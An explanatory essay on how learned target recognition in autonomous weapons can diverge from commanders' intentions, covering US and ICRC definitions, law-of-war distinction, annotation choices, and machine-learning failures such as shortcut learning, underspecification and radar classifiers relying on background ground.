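# When learned target recognition fails in autonomous weapons: intended and actual behaviour

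## Learned target recognition and where the gap opens

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Some of these weapons use learned target recognition, in which software decides what a camera or other sensor shows by applying a rule that developers fitted to labelled example images rather than wrote by hand. The software might, for instance, sort the people in view into armed and unarmed. The weapon's behaviour can depart from what people intended, and the departure can begin long before launch. This makes the weapon hard to judge for the lawyer who reviews it, the tester, the commander who authorises its use and, if a strike goes wrong, the investigator.

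### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over the law of war, uses a definition close to the one above. In the ICRC's account, as reported by Outlook India, sensors detect characteristics such as heat, movement, shape or speed, and software compares them with a target profile, the sensor pattern that the weapon treats as a target. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports the ICRC's conclusion that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or exactly when and where the strike will fall. The commander who launches such a weapon chooses only a kind of target and an area, and the weapon strikes when sensor data match the profile.

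American policy uses nearly the same words. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, covers any weapon that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 edition had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the newer edition drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to make little difference. The category includes weapons with a supervisor who can break off an attack.

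The Department of Defense defines semi-autonomous weapons as those intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a general class of targets or a particular model of tank is not. A weapon sent to attack "armed people" in an area is therefore autonomous, because "armed people" is a class. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a drone swarm is launched at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether hunting them one by one still counts as attacking the group that the operator selected.

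The 2023 wording may already have been replaced, or may be soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. News searches found no reissued text, but one may exist. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, but notifying them does not make the text public. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the directive's review process into law and create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

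### Three ways of dividing the work

In the most common arrangement, a person picks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch. The operator marks a vehicle on the video feed, and the drone stays locked on to it through the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and Hindustan Times reports that Russia and Ukraine both use it routinely. In tests that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry says a human still decides on the use of the technology.

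In other systems, software proposes a target and a person approves it. The American company Anduril sells Altius drones that can recognise and track targets by themselves, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that the operator makes the final decision on each engagement. Software can also propose targets well before any drone takes off. +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported that two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel, generate and rank targets for human approval. The Israeli military rejects that description and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

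Finally, the weapon may select its own targets. Operators send it to an area, and it attacks whatever matches its target profile. Such weapons predate the current wave of AI. The Israeli Harpy drone was finding and destroying radar emitters in the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

Military writers often describe these arrangements by the human's place in a "loop". The Congressional Research Service equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, supervised autonomous weapons with a human on the loop, and full autonomy with a human out of the loop. These terms are convenient, but "in the loop" covers operators who do very different amounts of looking. It includes both an operator who searches for a vehicle and marks it and one who presses "approve" on a box that software has drawn.

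An outsider can't tell which arrangement a weapon uses by looking at its hardware, since the same airframe, camera and computer can serve in any of them. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya engaging convoys and retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes this.

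The consequences of a recognition error depend on how the target is selected. Suppose the software classifies an unarmed person as armed. Under last-mile autonomy, a person has already chosen the target, so this false positive should not matter much, although the software can still lose its lock or shift to something nearby. When the software proposes targets, the false positive appears on a screen, where a person may catch it. When the weapon selects its own targets, the attack can be prevented only by limits people set beforehand or, in a supervised weapon, by a supervisor who intervenes in time.

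### How far such weapons are in use, and what states have agreed

The thin public record contains far fewer examples of weapons that select their own targets than of last-mile autonomy. Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, a Russian munition that Just Security dates to February 2025, as able to choose and attack targets without an operator. Ukrainian investigators attribute a July 2026 strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia to a drone that chose its own target. Russia has not publicly confirmed that the targeting was autonomous.

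In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that lethal autonomous weapons were "not yet in widespread development", that US policy does not prohibit them, and that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country was building any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. But the same report describes a targeting doctrine, approved in April, under which the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a review by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of ten of the military's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten identify targets automatically. Three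 of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

Cost is unlikely to hold the technology back. Hindustan Times notes that a model which recognises only one kind of object needs no more than a consumer minicomputer, and that one such computer retails from $249. None of these accounts documents a fielded weapon that distinguishes armed people from unarmed ones. The targets they identify are mostly objects, such as radars, vehicles and fuel tanks. Distinguishing between people is harder, and the case for special rules depends most heavily on that problem.

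No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN framework that bans or restricts arms considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, extended the work for two more years. Anews reported that a group of governmental experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference did not mandate immediate negotiations, and repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target humans and on those that are unpredictable. Whether a weapon is unpredictable depends in large part on how it recognises its targets.

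### One image, from sensor to attack

Suppose a drone's camera passes over a village road at dusk, and a man is walking below with a long-handled hoe on his shoulder. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

The camera produces a grid of brightness and colour values. A detection step searches the grid for regions that resemble a person and draws a box around each, including one perhaps 40 pixels tall around the man. A classification step then gives the contents of that box a confidence score between 0 and 1 for the answer "armed", here 0.93. The system treats a classification as settled when its score exceeds a threshold, here 0.90, so the man now counts as armed. If he is also inside the area and the time window that the operators set, the weapon attacks. If a person must approve the attack, the approval would come just before it.

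Some real systems detect and classify in a single pass, and others combine many frames before producing a result, but the simple version shows most of what can go wrong. If the detection step misses a person, the classifier never receives an image of that person. If the box cuts off the man's hands, the classifier has to work from his posture. Each stage also discards information, because the system reduces the scene to a box, the box to a number, and the number to a yes or no. After the threshold, the rest of the system can't distinguish a hoe that scored 0.93 from a rifle that scored 0.93.

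It also helps to notice who decided what. Some person picked 0.90, and an investigator can ask why. Nobody picked 0.93.

### A written rule and a fitted one

For some targets, an engineer can write out the recognition rule. A weapon built to attack radars might treat an emitter as a target if its frequency lies in a certain band and its pulses repeat at a certain interval. The rule can be flawed, for example because a civilian radar uses the same band, but a reviewer can read it and raise that problem before anyone buys the weapon.

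Nobody knows how to write a workable rule of that sort for "person holding a weapon" in terms of pixels, because rifles can appear at any angle and in any light, and may be half hidden. So developers collect images, and annotators label each one "armed" or "unarmed". A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels as closely as the procedure can make them. The result is still a rule, because it turns any image into a score. But it exists only as those numbers, so a reviewer who opens the file will find no line in it about rifles.

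Training improves only the learned rule's agreement with the labels on the training images, so the intentions of the commander or the lawyer can affect the rule only through the choice of images and labels. Many different rules can match the same labels but classify a new image differently, and the designers do not choose which of these rules training produces. A reviewer therefore cannot approve a learned rule by reading it. Someone has to run it on images and count the errors, and the count is informative only to the extent that those images represent what the weapon will encounter in use.

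### Where intention and behaviour part

Intention and behaviour can come apart in three places, which follow the order in which people make and use the weapon.

*From intention to specification.* A commander wants to attack only enemy fighters. The specification is the written statement of what the system should treat as a target and under which limits. It has to express the commander's intention in terms a sensor can register, such as "a person carrying a rifle". That description includes a farmer guarding his animals with a rifle and excludes a fighter who has left his rifle in a truck. A weapon that met this specification perfectly would still attack people the commander never meant to attack, and better training images would not prevent this.

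*From specification to learned rule.* The specification mentions rifles, but the model learns only from labelled images. If most of the armed people in those images stand on open ground, a model that responds to open ground will match the labels fairly well. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the designers meant. The written specification remains correct, and no document records that the model relies on a different feature.

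A gap can open between the rule a model has learned and how the weapon behaves in the field. Suppose the model did learn to respond to rifles, but from sharp daytime pictures. The weapon is then used over a dusty road at dusk, with its camera higher than any in the training set. This difference between the conditions of training and those of use is called distribution shift, and it can make a rule that worked well before give poor answers. Factors outside the model, such as a decoy, a damaged lens or an operator who misreads the display, can also affect what the weapon does.

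An autonomous weapon could kill a man carrying a hoe because of any of three failures. The specification may have told annotators to label every long object on a shoulder as a weapon. The specification may have been sound, but the training images contained no farm tools. Or the model may be able to tell hoes from rifles at noon but not at dusk. The strike would look the same from the outside in each case, but the first failure calls for a new specification, the second for new training data and the third for a restriction on when commanders may use the weapon. Different people made the relevant decisions in each case.

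### "Failure" and "unintended engagement"

The Department of Defense's glossary defines a failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality" or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". The causes it lists include human error, faulty interaction between human and machine, malfunctions, coding errors, cyber-attacks, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

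Distribution shift fits the last of these fairly well. A shortcut doesn't fit any of them well, since the code ran correctly, no enemy interfered, and the situation may have been ordinary. But the list is open-ended, and a weapon that responds to open ground is not performing "as intended", so the definition still covers it. The words "or designed" are more open to dispute, because a weapon built to a poor specification performs exactly as designed. On the more natural reading it has still failed, because falling short of either the intention or the design is enough, but a manufacturer might well disagree.

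An unintended engagement is the use of force against "persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend" as targets of US operations. The term also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Failures and unintended engagements overlap, but they are not the same. If the model classifies an armed person as unarmed, a false negative, and the weapon flies on, a failure has occurred without an engagement.

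In its glossary, the Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. It adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging. It gives no number for "acceptable".

The definition depends on what commanders or operators intended, which also makes it hard to apply to a weapon that selects its own targets. A commander who launches such a weapon has a description in mind rather than a particular person. The man with the hoe is an easy case because he does not fit the description. The farmer with the rifle does fit it, and the model classifies him correctly, but whether he was an intended target depends on what the commander meant by "armed".

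## Stating the target: fighter, armed person, label

The farmer's rifle does little to settle whether anyone may lawfully attack him. Under the law of war, that depends on which force he belongs to, if any, and on what he is doing, and a camera records neither directly. Specification writers therefore use "armed" as a stand-in for "someone we may lawfully attack", and annotators then decide what "armed" looks like in a picture. Both steps change who becomes a target, even if the model never makes a mistake.

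### Whom soldiers may attack

The basic rule is distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants "at all times". The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so these rules bind it only where they are also customary law.

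The definition of a civilian depends on the kind of conflict. In a war between states, according to the ICRC's *Civilian person*, a civilian is anyone who is neither in the armed forces nor part of a *levée en masse*, a spontaneous rising of inhabitants against an invader. In other armed conflicts, a civilian is anyone who belongs to neither a state's forces nor an organised armed group. The ICRC counts people as members of such a group if they have a "continuous combat function", meaning that fighting is their lasting role. The other side may attack these members at any time, even when they are unarmed, but the ICRC acknowledges that they are very difficult to tell from civilians in practice.

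Civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A herder who joins an ambush loses that protection while he takes part and regains it afterwards, provided he has not joined the group. The ICRC's guidance mentions the old dilemma of whether someone can be a protected farmer by day and a targetable fighter at night.

A civilian can take a direct part in hostilities without carrying a gun. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), the war ethicist Nathan Wood writes that acting as a lookout, calling in mortar fire by phone, carrying supplies to combat units and laying improvised bombs can all qualify. But according to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, civilians don't lose their protection because they are accused of supporting an armed group or taking part indirectly.

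Fighters can gain protection too. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The ban also covers anyone an attacker *should* recognise as out of the fight, so failing to look does not excuse an attack.

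Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The Protocol governs wars between states, and the ICRC's glossary includes this rule only in its definition of civilians for those wars. Wood argues that the rule also holds in internal conflicts, because the ICRC's commentary bases civilians' protection on their inoffensive character, not their nationality. If he is right, an attacker in either kind of conflict must presume that a person is a civilian unless there is enough evidence otherwise. Carrying a rifle is some evidence, but it is weaker in areas where more civilians carry one.

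### Forty people with guns

In a hypothetical district, 40 adults carry guns. Fifteen of them are fighters in an armed group, and the other 25 are herders and guards who take no part in the fighting. Ten more fighters are not carrying guns today.

A detector that never errs would flag all 40 armed people and nobody else, so a tester who compared its output with the label "armed" would find no mistakes. But the law protects 25 of those 40 people (62.5%), and the detector would also miss the 10 of the 25 fighters who are unarmed.

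The 62.5% depends on who carries guns in the district. If only five herders and guards did, the protected share would be 5 in 20, or 25%. Over a trench line that every civilian had left, it might be close to zero. The share can also change within minutes. If three of the 15 armed fighters lie beside their rifles, too badly wounded to fight, it rises to 28 in 40, or 70%, although the same 40 people are in view.

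Robert Sparrow, a philosopher and critic of autonomous weapons, suggested a stand-in of this kind in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015). A robot might identify enemy troops by treating as a soldier every human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. He thought machines might manage this task, but doubted that they could soon tell insurgents from civilians in a city. In the district, his rule would pick out the same 40 people.

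*Target profiles* (2019) explains the problem using the anti-personnel mine, a much older weapon. The paper is by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the Protocol's provision on weapon reviews. A mine is meant for enemy soldiers, but its target profile may be no more than "a weight above 10 kilograms", which also fits other people, animals and vehicles. The group distinguishes the intended targets from everything that matches the profile, and argues that a commander needs to know what is in both sets. "Armed person" is a much more specific profile than a weight, but most of what it matches in the district is still not an intended target.

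Where the enemy wears uniform, the uniform might be a better cue than the gun because it is a stronger sign of status, and Wood maintains that machines can already recognise combat dress. But the fighters in the district wear ordinary clothes, and a detector trained on uniforms might well pick out the guards instead.

### From category to label

Once the specification names "armed persons" as the target, someone has to write instructions for the annotators. Militaries rarely publish such instructions, so the cases here are invented.

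A man walks away from the camera with a rifle slung across his back. He is armed if the instructions define "armed" as carrying a firearm, but not if they define it as holding one ready to use. Both definitions are defensible, but they produce weapons that flag different people. Suppose that 20 of the 25 herders and guards sling their rifles, and so do 10 of the 15 armed fighters. A perfect detector for rifles held ready would flag only ten people, five of them protected. The protected share of those flagged would fall from 62.5% under the carrying definition to 50%, but the weapon would be far less useful to the commander because it would miss 20 of the 25 fighters.

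A photo shows a boy holding a plastic rifle that looks real. An annotator who knows from the caption that it is a toy may label him "unarmed", and the model would then have to learn a difference that may not be visible in the image. If annotators are told to label by appearance, they will label him "armed", and the trained detector can flag children with toys while still matching its labels.

The long-handled hoe is different because a close look would usually show what it is. But annotators work quickly, and the object may be a few pixels wide. Project managers who worry about missed gunmen might use the instruction sheet to tell annotators to mark unclear objects as weapons. That would reverse the doubt rule, and the legal reviewer may never have read the sheet.

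When an object is half hidden behind a wall or a body, annotators tend to use the scene to guess what it is. The same dark edge may look like a rifle beside a checkpoint and like a pipe beside a building site. An annotator who does this puts a guess about the person's role into a label that is supposed to describe an object.

The annotators' doubts can also disappear from the record. Suppose three people label each image and the majority label is used. If two choose "armed" and one disagrees, the image enters the training set as "armed", just as if all three had agreed. Developers could add a third label, "unclear", but they would still have to decide what the weapon does with it. If they discard the unclear images instead, the model won't be trained on doubtful cases, which the weapon will still encounter. The doubt rule also affects how high to set the threshold, but by then much of the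 doubt may already be missing from the labels.

Some facts do not appear in a single image. A man bending over with a rifle in his hands may be putting it down to surrender or picking it up to shoot, and the label "armed" is correct in both cases.

### The argument about protected emblems

Some people and objects protected by the Geneva Conventions carry a red cross, red crescent or red crystal, and intentionally attacking them is a war crime. In 2026 Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argued that American testing neglects these emblems. The Pentagon requires legal review of autonomous weapons, but it has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise humanitarian workers and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. The article proposes pass/fail tests in which an algorithm must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. It also proposes that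 commanders confirm, before deployment, that developers have validated the system for local aid organisations and civilian conditions.

The claim about the rules is firmer than the claim about practice. The article says only that emblems "appear to be absent from training sets" or that models treat them as background, and outsiders can't easily check this. A developer may well test for emblems without being ordered to.

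The article's remedy, an emblem test, also fits some of its cases poorly. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children, after the military mistook water jugs he was loading into his car for explosives. The test would have helped only if the car carried an emblem, and the article mentions none. It also acknowledges that nobody outside the military can know how the car was selected. The World Central Kitchen convoy that Israeli forces struck in April 2024 was visibly marked, but a charity's logo is not one of the Geneva emblems. A model would have to learn many such logos and keep up with new ones, which the article acknowledges is difficult.

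Article 36 raised a more basic objection before this proposal appeared. If a weapon holds fire only when it detects a listed sign, civilians have to identify themselves, whereas the law presumes that people are civilians until there is evidence otherwise. Fighters may also misuse an emblem once they know that it stops certain weapons.

An emblem test still seems worth having, because it can take a hospital or a medic off the list of targets. But it would be dangerous to treat a pass as proof that the weapon meets the requirement of distinction in general. None of the 25 herders and guards in the district wears a red cross, so a weapon could pass every emblem test and still attack them all.

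### Whether a target profile can capture status

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues against using these weapons on people. Because commanders do not choose the individual target, they must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make throughout the area and time in which it is active. The ICRC considers this possible only for targets whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike. An enemy warship will normally still be a military objective an hour later, but a person may have surrendered, been wounded or stopped taking part. A profile written in advance also cannot cover every way people move and behave in war. The ICRC therefore finds attacks on people by such weapons "difficult if not impossible" to reconcile with distinction, and wants a treaty to prohibit them.

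Article 36 reaches the same conclusion, partly for a different reason. The group argues that a weapon that attacks whatever produces a certain sensor pattern reduces people to data points, which it considers wrong even when the person is an enemy soldier and the classification is correct. Better recognition would not answer that objection. In *Targeting people* (2019), the group argues for a prohibition but adds that this alone would not be enough. Moyes (2019), writing for the same group, would also prohibit target profiles built by machine learning if commanders do not know what triggers the use of force. That rule could also prohibit a weapon that attacks only tanks.

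Wood thinks the critics have misread the law. He argues that the rule of distinction applies to attacks, and that a rifle or an artillery shell can't distinguish between people either. In his view, commanders must know what a weapon does badly and not use it where those weaknesses would lead to unlawful harm. A weapon's limits reduce its lawful uses without making every use unlawful. He also says critics define "autonomous weapon" too broadly, since the term covers missile interceptors and anti-radar missiles that navies and air forces have used for decades, mostly in situations where it wasn't hard to tell who was a civilian.

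Wood's complaint about definitions is the weaker part of his case, because he adopts the same broad definition himself. He has a point against anyone who claims that no autonomous weapon can satisfy distinction, but the ICRC doesn't claim this. It describes the existing use of these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and would restrict most of them without banning them.

His main argument is stronger and fits the invented district quite well, since the same detector could be lawful over an empty trench line and unlawful over the herders. Wood would not defend using it in the district either. He writes that soldiers often have to hold fire until a person does something hostile when fighters and civilians look alike. He says an autonomous weapon could follow the same policy by checking whether someone is armed and then how they are using their weapon, for instance whether they are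 aiming it at friendly troops.

On a quiet day, a weapon with that rule would flag nobody in the district, sparing all 25 herders and guards but missing all 25 fighters. Sparrow, discussing a similar limit, expected enemy troops to learn to stop firing whenever such a weapon came near, which he considered perfectly ethical. The rule would also need context, because a guard who shoots at cattle thieves is armed and firing but is not taking part in the war. Telling his shots from an ambush may require knowing who the thieves are.

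#### The janitor with the mop

In Wood's hardest example, five to ten civilians work inside an enemy command centre in a city. He stipulates that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate to the military gain. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers, whom it recognises by their uniforms, but would probably also kill three to five civilians because it mistakes mops and brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that the drone is lawful if the bomb is, and that choosing the bomb would be unlawful because commanders must minimise civilian harm.

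He is plainly right about the number of deaths. The dispute is about whether the janitor's death is the same kind of event in both cases, since the bomb kills him because he is near the target, while the drone selects him. Wood replies that the commander's target is the command centre either way, and that a drone can't "attack" anyone because it only carries out a process that a person started. The ICRC, by contrast, treats each occasion on which a weapon selects and engages someone as a separate attack, beginning at activation, which would make the janitor himself the object of an attack. It acknowledges that opinions differ.

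*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) makes Wood's position harder to defend. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at Exeter, argues that this duty applies to the actual person or object selected, so nobody can fully meet it when they activate the weapon. He therefore disagrees with the ICRC, which wants the assessment finished by then. He examines how operator and machine might divide the verification, and does not treat the problem as a reason for a ban. But if he is right, the commander who launches the drone has verified only a building and a category of person, and nobody has checked whether the janitor is a lawful target.

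The example is also persuasive largely because it involves a building. Commanders already know that most people inside are military, and the alternative to the drone is a bomb that would kill them all. The district has no command centre to aim at, and nobody could justify bombing the whole place to reach 25 fighters. Being more precise than a bomb doesn't justify using the drone there, because bombing the district was never a lawful option.

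#### Surrender and the wounded

Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons rests on the difficulty of recognising surrender. The signals vary between countries and kinds of unit, so he argues that recognising surrender means recognising an intention. A machine would also have to tell real intentions from pretended ones, since some troops feign surrender and then resume firing. Computer vision has improved so much since he wrote in 2015 that his doubts about machine perception now carry less weight, but his argument about intention doesn't depend on them.

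Wood replies from the text of the Protocol that a soldier must *clearly* express an intention to surrender, so the attacker has no duty to read minds. A machine could learn to recognise a pattern such as laying down arms and raising both hands, and Wood cites claims that South Korean sentry guns already recognise several signs of surrender. These are only claims, but the legal point is a good one. It also makes feigned surrender less of a problem, because a weapon could spare everyone who gives the signal, whether sincere or not. This would put the side using the weapon at a disadvantage, which Sparrow expects the enemy to exploit.

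The two also differ over how good a machine has to be. Sparrow sets out three possible standards without choosing among them: the actual record of human soldiers, the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and something close to perfection. Wood relies on a rule from the trials after the Second World War, under which courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. So a pilot need not notice a wounded man whom an infantryman in the trench would have to spare. Wood adds that a weapon's poor sensors limit where its user may deploy it, rather than excusing the user.

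Wood's position is strongest where two uniformed armies face each other across land that civilians have left. Article 36 suggests this may be the only setting where existing law would permit a weapon that targets people. Even there, a profile for "uniformed and armed" would match a soldier lying unconscious with his rifle across his legs. Wood accepts in a footnote that such weapons arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight. Otherwise, he writes, commanders must use them only in ways that avoid the problem, such as in a single strike, so that the weapon cannot return to kill the people it has wounded.

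## What the model learns from its training images

A weapon's target recognition model is trained in much the same way as a photo app's, and a model trained this way can do very well in testing without anyone knowing which image features it responds to.

### From labelled images to a rule

The developers set some of the labelled images aside and train on the rest. At the start, the model's internal numbers, called weights, are random or come from a model trained for another task, so the new model's confidence scores for "armed" mean little. The training software gives the model a small batch of images, compares its scores with the labels, and uses a formula called the loss to turn each mismatch into a penalty.

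Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, trained a radar classifier with a common formula, the cross-entropy loss. In its simplest form, the penalty for an image is minus the natural logarithm of the score that the model gave to the correct label. If the model gives an image of an armed person a score of 0.93 for "armed", the penalty is 0.07. If it gives a score of 0.10, the penalty is 2.30. A confident error therefore adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one.

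The labels determine what counts as an error. Suppose the man with the hoe had been in the training set and the model had given him a score of 0.93 for "armed". If the annotator labelled him "unarmed", the model gave the correct label a score of only 0.07, and the penalty is 2.66. If the annotator mistook the hoe for a rifle and labelled him "armed", the penalty is only 0.07, and training will barely change the model's score.

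An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The software shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch. In *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance*, Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues (2020) built a handgun detector for security cameras and trained it with 60 passes through its training images.

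Developers set aside some images as a test set to check whether the model has merely memorised its training images, but both sets usually come from the same source. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues took some of their training images and one of their two test sets from the same collection of frames from 12 YouTube clips. A good result on such a test is evidence only of the model's average performance on further images of the same kind.

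### Many rules, one test score

If two rules give the same answers on nearly every picture in the collection, a model will score about the same on a test set from that collection whichever rule it learned. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could produce many different models that test about equally well.

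Researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same everyday photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On the ordinary test, accuracy varied by about 0.1 percentage points around an average of 75.9%. When the researchers pixelated the test photos, accuracy fell and the spread grew to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as wide. A copy's rank on the ordinary test barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated photos. Even on the ordinary photos, two copies with nearly identical overall accuracy typically gave different labels to 16% of the images.

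These images showed household objects and animals, not people with rifles, and the networks are now old. But D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger network first trained on a vast additional image collection, and in a medical model for detecting eye disease. Results from ten copies of the medical model varied more on pictures from a type of camera that was absent from training. A weapon whose camera has been replaced is in a quite similar position.

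A legal reviewer who approves a model approves one particular set of weights. If the manufacturer later retrains the model on the same images with a different random seed, the new version may pass the same test using a different rule. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that tests on familiar kinds of image are not a reliable way to choose between such models, and that a good result on unfamiliar images can also be an accident.

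### How a jacket can carry the label

In an invented example, a training set contains 500 images of armed people and 500 of unarmed people. Of the armed people, 450 wear camouflage, as do 50 of the unarmed people. A rule based only on clothing, which labels everyone in camouflage as armed and everyone else as unarmed, gets 900 of the 1,000 images right.

A different rule uses only what people are holding. It misses 50 half-hidden rifles and mistakes 50 tools for rifles, so it also gets 900 right. On a test set with the same mix, both rules have a 10% error rate and the same numbers of false positives and false negatives, so the result gives the developers no reason to prefer the rule they wanted.

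Training might well produce a model that combines the two rules. Suppose clothing and held objects mislead independently. A model that uses both is still right about 90% of the time, but it is confident when they agree and undecided when they conflict. Its average loss is about 0.18, against 0.33 for either rule alone, and training pushes towards lower loss. This model would give the man with the hoe a score of 0.50 in a plain shirt and 0.99 in a camouflage jacket. With a threshold of 0.90, the weapon would attack him in the jacket but not in the shirt.

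The model can also learn to treat posture as a sign that someone is armed. If most of the armed people in the training images hold both hands forward to aim, it may classify a man pushing a wheelbarrow as armed.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated such a shortcut with drawings of stars and moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three features distinguished the stars from the moons: shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A simple network learned to use position, and did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the shapes. A different network design could not have used position in this way, so what a network learns depends on its designers' choices as well as the data.

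Position was a shortcut only because people intended the model to use shape. Camouflage is decent evidence that someone is a soldier, so it might be a legitimate feature if the specification named "soldiers", but not if it named "armed persons".

Some shortcuts have nothing to do with the people in the picture. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, so the hospital predicted the diagnosis fairly well. A weapon developer could create the same problem by taking images of armed people from combat footage and images of unarmed people from street cameras. The two sources would probably differ in sharpness, colour and viewing angle, and the model could learn to use any of those differences instead of the rifle.

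The remedy depends on how the shortcut arose. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish shortcuts that improve the fit to the training data from those that fit the data no better than the intended feature. In the first case, every copy of the model will tend to learn the shortcut, and retraining on the same images is unlikely to help. In the second, one copy may rely on the jacket while another relies on the rifle, and more images from the same source won't change this if they contain the same pattern. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that test sets often share such patterns with the training data, so accuracy stays high during evaluation.

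### The tank story

People who warn about shortcuts often tell a story about tanks. In the version that *Detecting Tanks* repeats, researchers took 100 photos of camouflaged tanks and 100 of trees, and trained a network on half of each. It classified the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tested the network on its own photos, where it did no better than chance. The network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the tank photos were taken on cloudy days and the tree photos on sunny days.

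*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* investigated the tank story and concluded that it probably never happened. In the version it tells, the network learned the time of day. In an online discussion, *machine learning and unintended consequences*, the earliest source one contributor could find was a 1992 paper that already called the story a legend.

The story is right that a test set from the same photo shoots would not have exposed the mistake. But a reviewer who cites it as a precedent is relying on folklore. Work on radar images, some of which show tanks, provides a better documented case.

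### Radar classifiers that recognise the ground

MSTAR is a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks. American researchers gathered it in the 1990s, and it has been the main benchmark for radar target recognition since. Modern networks correctly identify the vehicle in about 99% of its standard test images. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

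The result shows that the ground contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles. It doesn't quite show that a network trained on whole images uses that information, because the network trained on the blanked images had nothing else to learn from.

In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) divided each radar image into the vehicle, its shadow and the surrounding ground, and analysed eight networks trained on whole images. They measured each region's contribution by its Shapley value, which is the average amount that revealing the region raises the score for the correct vehicle, taken over every possible order of revealing the three regions. The ground accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total contribution. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, also relied most on the ground.

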